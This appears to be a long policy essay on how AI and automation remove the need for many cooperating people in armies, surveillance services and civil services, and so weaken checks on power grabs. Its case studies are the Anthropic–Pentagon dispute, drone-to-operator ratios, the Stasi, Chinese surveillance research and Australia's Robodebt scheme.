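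Anthropic's restriction was a weak cooperation check because it depended on a handful of executives, who could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the usage policy. When they used their authority, Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer. Forethought had hoped that terms of service would protect against a power grab because a government cannot rewrite them alone. But the Pentagon banned Anthropic instead of changing its terms, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon as the ban came in.

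The appeals ruling also matters for proposals to build AI that refuses illegitimate orders. If trained refusals count as manipulation, the Pentagon has a legal ground for excluding a developer whose model would refuse to fire on a crowd. The majority had a narrower worry, that Claude might fail at tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and covered by its contract, but the Pentagon itself decides which tasks it considers necessary.

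### Unreliable machines and disobedient soldiers

Anthropic said it kept Claude out of autonomous weapons because Claude could not yet do the job reliably and a mistake could be grave. This is a good reason in 2026, but it would stop being one if the technology improved enough. If a later system mistook civilians for fighters half as often as trained soldiers do, anyone who had defended human control only on grounds of accuracy would have to support using it instead of soldiers.

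The other argument for human control is that soldiers can refuse orders. Better AI does not weaken this argument and may strengthen it, since someone plotting to seize power would want a weapon that carries out every order perfectly. The Korean troops who dawdled at the National Assembly were performing badly by military standards, but such a weapon would not have delayed.

Soldiers do not reliably refuse abusive orders. In Beijing in 1989, Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army, refused to lead it against the protesters. His superiors replaced him, his troops obeyed his successor and went in, and soldiers killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands. Human soldiers also commit crimes that a well-designed autonomous system might not. The case for human soldiers is only that mass refusal is possible and that a leader has to worry about it.

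The argument that soldiers can refuse orders mostly supports rules about the use of force at home. A gunner's freedom to refuse does little to protect democracy when he is shooting at an invading tank column, and armies have good reason to want him to obey. It matters when the target is a parliament, a crowd or a newspaper office in his own country. The reliability argument is broader, because it applies wherever people could die by mistake.

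### How many people "human judgment" requires

The Pentagon issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not prohibit autonomous weapons, but it requires testing, legal review and, for many systems, approval by senior officials before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive the senior approval when the military need is urgent.

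Most of this addresses reliability. None of it specifies how many people must take part in an attack, and neither did Anthropic's clause. A ban on fully autonomous weapons still allows one person to direct a very large number of nearly autonomous ones.

A force of 1,000 armed drones needs 1,000 operators at one per drone, but only 10 at one per 100 drones. An officer could claim that both involve human judgment. In an invented example, 2 per cent of 1,000 trained operators would attack a crowd if ordered to, which gives a plotter 20 willing people. If each operator who joins the plan has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one of n operators does so is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

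| Drones per operator | Operators for 1,000 drones | Drones that 20 willing operators could fly | Chance of exposure if every post is filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 20 | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 100 | 200 | 63% |
| 100 | 10 | all 1,000 | 10% |

The average operator is no more willing to obey in the last row than in the first, but a plotter who needs only ten people can choose them carefully, and all ten may be loyal. The table treats leaks as independent, which is crude because one leak may encourage others or deter them. It also omits the people who charge, arm and launch the drones. Counting them would raise the number of people needed, but those who do not know the target have no real veto.

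Actual ratios vary widely. When Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases in June 2025, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that it had used 117 drones with a matching number of operators. That September a Ukrainian officer told The Wall Street Journal that a three-drone operation using swarm software needed three people, where it would otherwise have needed nine. Nobody had to repeal a rule to get from nine to three. (An operator who only confirms targets that software has picked raises a further problem, which Israel's Lavender system illustrates.)

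### Pressure from the war in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine shows why armies want weapons that depend less on human control. The pilot of a small attack drone steers it by video over a radio link. A jammer near the target blocks the signal, often in the last few hundred metres, and the drone crashes or misses. Engineers on both sides have tried two remedies. One is to connect the drone to its pilot with a thin fibre-optic cable that unrolls behind it, which nobody can jam from a distance but adds weight and limits range. The other is to have the pilot mark a target and let onboard software fly the rest of the way.

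Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. On those figures, an army whose pilots steered every drone all the way to its target would need about five times as many drones to hit the same number of targets. No government at war is likely to accept that for the sake of a safeguard against a power grab at home.

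But the cable is a counterexample, because it defeats jamming and keeps a pilot in control. In the software version, a person still chooses the target. Jamming by itself creates pressure to automate the last stretch of flight. The pressure to have one person handle dozens of drones comes more from a shortage of soldiers, and it will continue even after any particular jammer is defeated.

Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2023 its members asked a group of experts to draft elements of an agreement and report to the review conference in Geneva in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single state that builds autonomous weapons can hold up the text. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution on autonomous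 weapons, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against.

A treaty on these lines might still do little to prevent power grabs. The experts' drafts refer to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which, like the Pentagon's phrase, doesn't specify how many people must be involved. The convention also excludes riots and other internal disturbances unless a new protocol provides otherwise. Its negotiators are trying to protect civilians in war, so a president's use of armed drones against demonstrators could fall outside its scope.

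American law does slightly more to expose changes to the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, than to prevent them. Defence acts passed in 2023 and 2024 require the Pentagon to notify Congress when it changes the directive and to report on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. These duties are a small burden, so they may well survive. They would warn legislators, but the department could still rewrite the directive without their approval.

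### Requiring people for force at home

A narrower rule would let armies automate for foreign wars but require that only human police and soldiers use force inside the country. It would constrain someone plotting a power grab only if it also set a numerical limit, such as at most one armed machine for each officer present, with that officer responsible for each shot.

Such a rule would do a lot to prevent a sudden coup, and would have preserved soldiers' chance to hesitate, as they did at the doors of the Korean Assembly. Its main weakness is that equipment can be moved. If a general could redirect 10,000 autonomous vehicles from the border to the capital, the law would stop protecting people once he did so. The rule therefore has to cover machines that could operate at home as well as those the government has assigned there. The government could keep such machines far from the capital, or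 have them built so that they will not arm within the country unless several people agree.

The efficiency loss looks small compared with that of a general ban. Police forces still consist of people, so keeping them costs almost nothing extra today. Even if machines became free, keeping 20,000 riot police at $100,000 each would cost $2 billion a year, compared with an American defence budget of about $1 trillion. There are safety drawbacks too. In 2016 Dallas police used a robot carrying explosives to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead, and anyone writing a strict rule would have to decide whether an officer guiding the robot by hand is enough. The one-to-one rule suggested above would allow it.

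A rule requiring human police would probably erode more slowly than one requiring human soldiers in a foreign war, because no rival army gains when a city's police remain human. Public opinion can also help. In 2022 San Francisco's supervisors voted to let police robots use deadly force in extreme situations, then reversed the decision a week later after protests. But exceptions would come during emergencies, after a terrorist attack or a riot in which officers died, and a plotter can claim an emergency. Yoon's commanders told their troops that the emergency concerned North Korea. Requiring the legislature to approve any exception, for a few days at a time, would make that excuse harder to use.

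### Splitting command

Forethought proposes dividing command over military AI among several officials. This would help even if an army had no soldiers left who could refuse orders, but the effect depends on how command is divided.

Officials could each command a separate part of the force. This would prevent one person from ordering all of it into the capital, but it would also let more people attempt a power grab with the part they command. Davidson's point about a disloyal tenth applies here too, so separate commands protect a country only if the other officials are ready to step in.

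Alternatively, several officials could have to agree before the force acts at all. If any three of five must approve, a plotter needs three people instead of one. The arrangement can also work when up to two of them are unavailable. If each official can be reached 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, at least three will be available about 99 per cent of the time, but all five only 59 per cent of the time.

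Three people are far fewer than the thousands an army used to require, so the leverage depends almost entirely on who the three are. A president who appoints all five and can dismiss them still has command. American nuclear weapons have a related problem. Launch officers work in pairs, which guards against one of them going rogue, but their job is to check that an order is authentic. The president needs nobody's consent to give the order, so the second officer does not restrain a rogue president.

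Requiring joint approval for every engagement would cause unacceptable delays, since an air-defence system may have only seconds to respond. An hour's discussion would do little harm when a government is making the rarer decisions to use armed systems inside the country or to change whose orders the systems obey. Requiring joint approval only for those two decisions would reduce efficiency only slightly and give a later government less reason to abolish the requirement.

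A president might still resist, arguing that he alone commands the armed forces. But Hegseth's complaint about Anthropic, that unelected executives were trying to seize a veto, would not apply to officials confirmed by the legislature. Unlike Anthropic, these officials would also have the right to see what the systems were doing. The arrangement would be worth little unless at least one of them had a fixed term that the president could not cut short.

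## Surveillance staff from the Stasi to automated monitoring

Armed force is of little use to a plotter who cannot find the people he wants to arrest. In Seoul, the deputy head of the intelligence service refused to help Yoon find the people on his list. Governments that monitor their own people have needed many intelligence officials, and East Germany employed more of them relative to its population than even the Soviet Union did. Its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, shows how much labour surveillance took when people had to do nearly all of it. It also shows that a very large staff may do little to restrain a country's rulers.

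### What the Stasi's staff did

In 1989 the Stasi had about 91,000 full-time employees, or one for every 180 of East Germany's roughly 16.4 million people. *Piercing the Veil of Secrecy* (Pei, 2024) reports that the KGB had one officer for every 595 Soviet citizens. The Stasi also relied on unofficial informers, people with ordinary jobs who reported on colleagues, neighbours and friends. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) describes a study that counted about 189,000 of them in 1989 and found that their main motive was political conviction. Employees and informers together made up roughly one East German in 60.

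Most of the Stasi's daily work was slow. In ProPublica's *How the Stasi Spied on Social Networks*, the historian Gary Bruce sums up its main tools as "mail, telephone, and informants". Stasi-Mediathek, an online archive of Stasi records, describes how the mail department worked. Staff compared passing letters with large boards of wanted names and addresses. Couriers took the selected letters to Stasi offices, where other staff steamed them open, copied them, and resealed or kept them. The department also kept an alphabetical card index of who wrote to whom, with details added from the police register of residents.

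Following one person took even more time. Truthdig's *You Know Who Else Collected Metadata?* describes a Stasi file in which an agent began tailing a man at 4.15 on a Friday afternoon. The man went into his flat at 9.38 p.m. and turned out the lights, but the agent stayed until seven the next morning, when a colleague took over and apparently followed the man until ten that night. The Stasi learned very little from almost thirty hours of work.

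The Stasi archive takes up 111 kilometres of shelves and has 39 million index cards, according to the NZ Herald, or about 1.2 metres of paper and 430 cards for each officer. It is unclear how much of it anyone read again. Officers searched it mainly by looking up names on the cards, so they could not easily find out which people in one city had complained about the same factory in the past month.

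Reading more of the material it collected might not have helped the Stasi. *The Stasi and the East German Revolution of 1989* (2010) argues that the Stasi failed to predict the revolution because its officers shared the party's ideology and gave the leadership a distorted picture of society. Even during the revolution, the Stasi believed that presenting party policy more vigorously would end the discontent.

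### Leipzig, 9 October 1989

By that autumn, crowds were gathering in Leipzig every Monday after prayers for peace in the city's churches. Hertle's *Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen* describes how the state prepared for 9 October. Erich Honecker, the party leader, ordered officials to stop any further unrest at the outset. The Stasi's minister put his whole staff on duty and told them to carry their service weapons. The authorities assembled about 8,000 police, Stasi troops, soldiers and factory militiamen, and assigned another 5,000 party members and state employees to argue with the demonstrators. If a march formed anyway, the forces were to split it, surround the parts and arrest the leaders.

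The government was well informed. Three days earlier, police commanders had expected up to 50,000 demonstrators, and on the evening the interior ministry in Berlin watched the streets on a silent live video link. The Stasi also knew who many of the organisers were, and police had arrested one of them, Katrin Hattenhauer, the month before. She told the BBC's *East Germany 1989* that the state had not let her have a telephone, but would have listened to her calls if it had.

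More than 70,000 people came to the demonstration in Leipzig on October 9, 1989. Soon after 6.15 p.m. they set off along the ring road, and for the first time they dared to march past the Stasi's headquarters. At 6.35 the police chief got the interior minister to agree that the police should only protect themselves. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting party secretary in Leipzig, told them to do nothing unless someone attacked. He had also asked Egon Krenz, a senior leader in Berlin, whether to break up the march at the main station, but the marchers had already passed it by the time Krenz rang back. The Museum in der Runden Ecke's *October 9, 1989* gives Hackenberg more of the credit, saying he took it on his own authority to cancel the order to act when nobody could reach Honecker.

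Hertle thinks the forces lost the will to act because the crowd was so large. There were almost nine marchers for every man on the government's side, and the ministry's chief of staff saw no way to push them off the road. Many militiamen had in effect already refused. Only one battalion arrived at full strength, and five other units reached between 40 and 58 per cent. Half the men had stayed at home or changed sides. The commanders backed down before testing whether the police would shoot.

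The Stasi could tell the government who opposed it, but the government still needed people willing to use force against them. Soldiers and police who can refuse orders therefore offer some protection even when surveillance is thorough. If armed machines could have cleared the ring road, the ministry's video link would have been much more dangerous.

### How many listeners a government needs

Staff time limited how many people the Stasi could monitor. Suppose a government wants to monitor ten million people who each speak for one hour a day within reach of a phone or microphone. A listener on an eight-hour shift can cover eight people, so the government needs 1.25 million listeners. If all 91,000 Stasi employees had done nothing but listen, they could have monitored 728,000 people for an hour a day, about 4 per cent of East Germans.

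If software transcribes everything and passes 0.1 per cent to human reviewers, 1,250 people are enough to review the resulting 10,000 hours a day. At an invented price of ten cents per hour of speech, the software would cost $365 million a year. Paying 1.25 million listeners $20,000 each would cost $25 billion.

Most of what the reviewers hear would be innocent. Suppose 1,000 of the ten million hours concern a planned protest, and the software catches 900 of them but also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. It would then pass on about 10,900 hours, 92 per cent of them unrelated to any protest. A government that wants to avoid arresting the wrong people would need careful reviewers, but one that mainly wants to frighten the public may not bother with them.

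If the software also condenses each flagged hour into a summary that takes three minutes to read, fewer than 70 people can handle everything. A government could find 70 people who will keep quiet about the programme, but it could never find 1.25 million. These reviewers would also know much less than the old listeners. They could refuse to act on the passages the software selected, but might not know how many people the government was monitoring.

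### China's informants and cameras

Two bodies of research on China seem at first to disagree about how far this substitution has gone. In *The Sentinel State*, Pei (2023) argues that Chinese surveillance depends above all on labour. He based his estimates largely on published local government and police yearbooks, which sometimes contain figures that the central government keeps secret.

Pei estimates that China's domestic secret police have only 60,000 to 100,000 officers, or one for every 14,000 to 23,000 people. At the Stasi's ratio there would be 8.4 million, according to The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024). Ordinary police, officials and informants do most of the watching instead. China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024) gives his estimate of 9.8 to 15.4 million general informants, most of them unpaid, or 0.7 to 1.1 per cent of the population.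 China therefore has far fewer secret police officers per person than East Germany had, but a similar share of its people are informants.

Chinese officials and informants track between 7.3 and 12.7 million people on two watch lists. Around politically sensitive dates, local authorities may assign five people to watch a single important target. Most of what informants report is mundane. Pei found that only about 3 per cent of it is "enemy intelligence", which covers dissidents and banned religious groups (Cheung, 2024, *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State*).

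Pei thinks people can defeat the technology fairly easily, by wearing a mask or wrapping a phone in foil. He also says the system monitors known threats and cannot predict new ones, and the protests against Covid lockdowns in late 2022 caught Beijing by surprise. He expects that economic trouble could overwhelm the system if it doubled the share of people who needed watching from 1 to 2 per cent.

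Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, found that the technology does make a difference. They matched 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with police contracts for facial-recognition AI, by prefecture (roughly a city and its surroundings) and quarter. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, police purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations the following quarter.

It was harder to test whether the purchases then reduced unrest, because police buy AI where they expect trouble. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but which police can't control. They predicted unrest from local weather and from whether other places had unrest on the same day. Weather that favoured protest led to less unrest where police already owned a lot of AI. A stock of police AI one standard deviation larger cut the effect of the weather by about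 a quarter, and AI combined with high-resolution cameras cut it by about half. Cameras alone made no measurable difference, and neither did AI that other public bodies had bought.

The result is suggestive but not decisive. Police forces did not buy AI at random, and the basic estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level, though it is significant at the 5 per cent level with further controls. The unrest data come from news reports, and China censors news. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

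These findings are compatible with Pei's, since he estimated the size of the workforce and the economists measured what changes when police add software to it. They also found that forces hired fewer people in the year after buying the technology, and that more of the new recruits got desk jobs instead of patrols. This is direct evidence of machines replacing surveillance staff, but it covers police officers and doesn't show whether software can replace informants, who can report what someone said at dinner when a street camera can't. Pei's evidence also comes mostly from before capable language models spread, and he concedes that outsiders know little about how the technical side works.

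### Language models and crude rules

Facial recognition finds people the police are already looking for. A language model can read what millions of people write and pick out new suspects, which might remove the limitation Pei describes.

In March 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military eavesdropping agency, was building a language model from about 100 billion words of Arabic in intercepted Palestinian phone calls and messages. Training was still under way in the second half of 2024, and it was unclear whether the army had used the model since. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts, probably run from China, whose users had worked on a tool for finding social media posts about protests in Western countries. The tool's promoters said it sent reports to the Chinese authorities. Neither case shows how many analysts the software replaced.

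Public evidence about purchased data covers its purchase more than its analysis. American agencies have bought location records from commercial brokers, though they would normally need a warrant to get such records from phone companies. In 2025 the country's intelligence agencies were planning a shared portal for buying such data. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for the kind of analysis that would combine these records.

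A surveillance system doesn't have to be very accurate to help a government repress people. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six AI systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. It found that the features that enabled authoritarian practices, such as combined databases, gaps in regulation and officials who ignored safeguards, did not depend on highly accurate or advanced AI. In Xinjiang, police use advanced computer vision to collect data on the Uyghur minority, but simple rules determine whom they detain. In Moscow, the authorities introduced facial recognition so that metro passengers could pay with their faces. By 2022 it had led to the detention of 141 people for protesting, and police had also arrested past protesters ahead of major holidays.

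Six cases cannot show how common this is. Sania and colleagues also looked only for features that enable repression, leaving those that prevent it for later work. One of their cases hints at how prevention might work, because Amsterdam abandoned a welfare fraud detection system after audits found bias. But if crude systems are enough for repression, a rule that takes effect only once AI reaches some standard of accuracy would come too late.

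### Whether more staff would be a check

Needing many employees can restrain a government's surveillance because some of them refuse orders or leak information. Paying them can also limit how many people the government can watch, even if every employee is obedient.

Refusal by surveillance staff has been a poor check. The Stasi operated for four decades even though it relied on 280,000 officers and informers. Secret services recruit for loyalty and divide up the work, so the person who steams open a letter may never learn what happens to its author. Surveillance staff also have no equivalent of the moment when a soldier sees that he is facing unarmed civilians. Leaks are a more promising check. In 2013 a single contractor, Edward Snowden, revealed that American intelligence was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans, and Congress voted to end that programme two years later.

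Adding informers would make surveillance worse, because each one gives the state information it would not otherwise have. An analyst who must approve a search or sign a report can stop the state from using information it already holds. A law that required people to collect the data could recreate the Stasi's informer network, so human involvement should be required between collecting the data and acting on it.

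Rulers see some danger in a large surveillance staff. Pei told the China Media Project that a big central agency like the Stasi could eventually threaten the ruling party, and that China avoids this by spreading the work among many bodies. That threat offers the public little protection, since a secret police strong enough to overthrow the party might take its place.

The cost of labour is a more dependable limit on surveillance because it doesn't rely on anyone's courage. But software removes this limit, which raises the question of whether a law could restore it.

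### Warrants, caseloads, names and databases

The strongest rule would require a separate warrant for each target. Judges do not work for the agency and would have to consider one person at a time. If a judge could decide eight applications a day, 1,000 judges would need 1,250 working days to authorise the monitoring of ten million people. But judges know only what the agency tells them. They approved all four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign, and in 2019 the US Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in those applications.

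Police in most democracies already need a warrant or similar approval to tap a phone, so the rule would add only modest work at home, and the law can let officers start in an emergency and apply afterwards. The rule would add much more work for foreign intelligence. In 2023 American agencies had about 268,000 foreign targets abroad under Section 702, a law that doesn't require a warrant for each target. If each application took ten hours, individual warrants would occupy about 1,500 lawyers full-time. As with human soldiers, the argument for the rule is much stronger at home than abroad.

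Agencies are more likely to avoid a warrant rule than to get it repealed, and they avoided one by buying location data. Extending the rule is also hard. In April 2024 a proposal to require officials to get a warrant before searching Section 702 data for Americans' communications failed in the House of Representatives on a 212 to 212 vote. The Biden administration had argued that the requirement would slow down investigators tracing a threat.

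A cap on the number of targets per analyst would directly restore the limit that labour used to set. With a cap of 20, watching 100,000 people takes 5,000 analysts, and a government that wants to watch a million has to ask for the money to employ 50,000. The cap's effect depends on who counts as a target. It does not prevent mass monitoring if software processes the messages of ten million people and only those it flags count. If all ten million count, the government needs 500,000 analysts, which is almost a ban on monitoring at that scale.

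The cap could do real harm to counter-terrorism. In 2017 Britain's security service, MI5, had about 3,000 people under active investigation and another 20,000 whom it had previously investigated. Salman Abedi, who killed 22 people in Manchester that May, was one of the 20,000. Software could recheck all 20,000 every night, but a cap of 20 people per analyst would require 1,000 analysts, in an agency of roughly 4,000 people. After an attack like Abedi's, ministers would face great pressure to raise the cap, and they could present a change from 20 to 200 as a technical adjustment. Setting the number in a statute would at least force them to raise it openly.

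Naming the analyst responsible for each search would take very little effort. Flock Safety, an American company whose number-plate cameras operate in more than 6,000 cities, requires police to record why they search its data. Investigations cited by Sania and colleagues found that officers often gave reasons too vague for a useful audit. With a name, investigators would at least have someone to question, and the Korean convictions show that courts will sometimes punish people for what they did under orders. But without a cap on each analyst's caseload, a naming rule would not have much effect, because one loyal analyst could sign for thousands of searches a day.

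Limits on joining databases require no additional staff, because they preserve the role of the officials who already look after each set of records. If a tax office, a hospital and a metro operator keep separate files, a plotter has to persuade someone at each, rather than only the person who runs a combined system. Sania and colleagues recommend strict rules on sharing data between agencies and fixed limits on how long agencies may keep it.

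Separate files also make fraud harder to detect, and they can lead to deaths. In August 2001 an FBI criminal investigator asked to join the search for Khalid al-Mihdhar, an al-Qaeda member whom the CIA knew to be in the United States. Colleagues told him that the rules separating intelligence from criminal work did not allow it. Two weeks later al-Mihdhar helped hijack the aircraft that hit the Pentagon. The 9/11 Commission concluded that the FBI staff had misunderstood the rules, but Congress removed much of the separation anyway that October.

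These limits can also erode without an emergency. In March 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records, citing waste and fraud. Requirements to delete data protect better against such an order than restrictions on access, because a new president can quickly open a database to other agencies but cannot share records that have already been destroyed.

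## Civil servants and automated decisions: Australia's Robodebt and the US federal workforce

A government that has linked its databases still needs somebody to act on the data by demanding money, stopping a payment or opening a prosecution. Civil servants have usually done that work, and Luttwak expected them to keep doing it for whoever was in charge. Between 2015 and 2019 Australia handed part of it to software, which billed hundreds of thousands of people for welfare overpayments, many of which had never happened. The scheme, widely known as Robodebt, was not a power grab, and a lawyer points out in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* that it was not technically an AI system. But inquiries have since questioned the officials involved and documented in unusual detail what the replaced staff used to prevent and how the remaining staff behaved.

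### How averaging produced debts

Australian law bases each fortnight's benefit on what the recipient earned in that fortnight. Someone without work in March gets help in March, even if she earned well the previous October. Recipients reported their earnings to the Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid the benefits. The tax office instead held the total each employer had paid someone over a year or part of one.

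Robodebt compared the income a recipient had reported with the total her employer had reported. If they did not match, the Department of Human Services (DHS) asked her to explain the difference online. If she did not reply, or only confirmed the employer's total, the software spread that total evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had given, which was often the whole financial year. If the average was high enough to have reduced her benefit, the software recorded an overpayment. DHS added a 10 per cent penalty and could then deduct the money from her current benefits, take her tax refund or send debt collectors.

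Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student has no work for 13 fortnights and draws a benefit of $500 in each. She then finds a job, stops claiming and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights of the year. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, the calculation entitles her to only $50, instead of $500, for each fortnight she was out of work. She reported everything correctly and owes nothing, but the calculation produces a debt of 13 × $450, or $5,850, which the 10% penalty raises to $6,435.

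### The checks that DHS removed

DHS had compared its records with the tax office's for years, but a mismatch used to be only the start of an inquiry. barnoldlaw's law-blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the Royal Commission's account of the old method. Compliance officers took up about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not explain the difference, could require the employer to provide details. They also used averaging, but only in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement.

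In the student's case, an officer only had to notice that the job began after the benefit stopped. A payslip or a call to the employer would have shown this, and the officer would not have raised a debt. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), which investigated six people involved in the scheme, found that the old method had apparently overestimated the income of few people and led to few complaints, if any.

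DHS removed these checks because it had far more mismatches than its staff could review. In November 2014 a manager told her superiors that one year's tax data had produced 260,000 mismatches and that staff could review about 30,000 a year. The department also wanted to review 866,857 mismatches from three earlier years, which would have taken 29 years at that pace. The government expected the package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The savings depended on keeping staff out of the process, so DHS left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters and told officers to send people to the website.

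From September 2016 DHS sent 20,000 letters a week, which matched the number of files its officers had once reviewed in a year. In trials in 2015 only about 40 per cent of recipients had made contact, so DHS had reason to expect that averaging would decide most cases. By late January 2017, 99,404 recipients, or 76 per cent of those the online system had dealt with, had debts based on averaging.

Some officers still worked on these cases, but they could no longer veto the outcome. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* includes a whistleblower's account that DHS did not allow staff to check the software's results against evidence already on file.

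The government eventually repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. Bill Shorten, the minister responsible at the time, put the number of victims at 433,000, according to The New Daily (2023). The Royal Commission knew of several people who had died by suicide after the department claimed they owed it money.

### Who objected

The first objections came from the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy. At meetings with DHS in October 2014, one DSS official thought the idea laughable and another found it so bad that he wanted to swear, but neither let DHS know. In November David Mason, a policy official, wrote that averaging was inconsistent with the law and that he could not see how anyone would defend the resulting debts in a tribunal. An in-house lawyer reached a similar, more cautious conclusion in December,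 but nobody told DHS before Christmas.

In January 2015 Murray Kimber, a DSS branch manager, drafted an email saying that existing law did not support the proposal. The final wording was milder, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. In February DHS warned ministers that the law would have to change, and the social services minister, Scott Morrison, agreed to further work on that basis. But by early March the proposal going to Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was needed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a DHS general manager, had deliberately misled DSS officials by telling them the scheme would not use averaging. It cleared Morrison, who had relied on his departments' advice.

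Front-line staff objected as well. In 2016, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, wrote to her supervisor and an internal help desk about false debts. The Canberra Times reports that she warned that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people, and that she retired in mid-2017 after no one acted. She later told the Royal Commission about the flaws she had seen.

By then the press had taken up the story. In January 2017 the human services minister, Alan Tudge, learned that a member of staff had told a journalist about incorrect debts. He dictated a reply in less than 15 minutes and did not address them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal agencies, opened an inquiry. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at DSS, misled the Ombudsman's office, which concluded in April that the system complied with the law. (The National Anti-Corruption Commission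 found in 2026 that her conduct, like Withnell's, was corrupt, but that the admissible evidence would not support criminal charges.)

In several 2017 cases a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. DHS did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so few people heard of the rulings. The department had paused the scheme that January to fix its faults. According to The New Daily (2024), the public service commissioner found that the head of DHS, Kathryn Campbell, caused averaging to resume in August 2017 when she knew, or ought to have known, that it could produce inaccurate debts. He found 12 breaches of the public service's code of conduct by Campbell and 13 by her successor, though the anti-corruption body cleared Campbell of corruption. The government did not stop using averaging as the sole basis for debts until November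 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that parts of the process broke the law.

The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 that Robodebt had been "neither fair nor legal". It criticised how far public servants had gone to oblige ministers who wanted savings, and found dishonesty and collusion to hide that the scheme had no legal basis. *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt* (Mulgan, 2024) puts much of the blame on heads of legal divisions, who did not pass on their staff's doubts, and on senior leaders who never pressed for independent advice.

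Robodebt therefore fits Luttwak's low opinion of bureaucrats fairly well. Those with the power to stop the scheme went along with it, and the people who saw the problem lacked that power. Under the old method, too, officers could stop only individual wrong debts, one file at a time. Nobody had designed this file-by-file work as a safeguard against the government, but it limited how much harm a bad policy could do. Even if every officer had used averaging on every file, DHS would have sent only about 20,000 demands a year.

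### The American workforce since 2025

The United States is cutting its civil service while it buys AI for the staff who remain. By the Office of Personnel Management's count, about 317,000 federal employees left in 2025 and agencies hired 68,000. That brought the civilian workforce outside the postal service down to roughly 2.1 million. Most of those who left resigned or retired, and about 154,000 had accepted an offer of several months' pay to leave. In July 2025 the Supreme Court let the administration keep planning large layoffs while lawsuits continued, without deciding whether any particular plan was lawful.

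The administration has also moved to weaken job protection. Most career employees can appeal against dismissal to an independent board. In January 2025 Trump revived a first-term plan to take that right from officials whose work influences policy by moving them into a category now called Schedule Policy/Career. The Office of Personnel Management issued the final rule in February 2026 and expected it to cover about 50,000 posts, or 2 per cent of the workforce. Posts move into the category only when the president names them in a further order. The rule forbids dismissal for political disloyalty but makes each agency responsible for protecting its own whistleblowers. Unions have challenged the plan in court.

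Meanwhile, agencies have found many more uses for AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 571 uses at 11 agencies in 2023 and 1,110 a year later. Uses of generative AI, which produces text or images, rose from 32 to 282. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies their assistants for a dollar. White House rules issued in April 2025 require human oversight of AI that affects people's rights or benefits, but an agency can waive the requirement.

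ProPublica reported in June 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group then associated with Elon Musk, had used a language model to pick out Veterans Affairs contracts to cancel. The tool read only the opening pages of each contract and valued some contracts worth about $35,000 at $34 million. The engineer who wrote it said he would never advise anyone to simply follow its recommendations.

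There is little public evidence that AI caused many of the departures. Cuts alone do not help a leader who wants to misuse the state. The tax service, for example, lost about a quarter of its staff in the first half of 2025, which left fewer people to audit anyone, including the president's critics. The risk of misuse grows if the government then uses software to restore that capacity instead of replacing the staff.

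### Whether civil servants slow abrupt change

In *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (2025), security technologist Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders observe that a president's order often has no real effect until it changes what public servants do. Because there are so many public servants, and career staff usually outlast presidents, the government changes direction slowly. The law always leaves room for judgment, and in a human bureaucracy thousands of people share that judgment.

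Replacing one AI system with another, or rewriting its instructions, would be much easier than replacing tens of thousands of officials. Schneier and Sanders give the examples of a welfare programme that begins to favour one group after a single change to its prompt, immigration officers who receive a new list of priorities, and a regulator that stops looking at a particular company. They add that AI companies could alter such systems without the public noticing, and that political leaders can pressure those companies.

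Their argument is sound about the direction of the change but probably overstates the contrast. A government with money and willing recruits can replace people more easily than the argument implies. The Department of Homeland Security said in January 2026 that Immigration and Customs Enforcement had grown from 10,000 officers to 22,000 in about a year.

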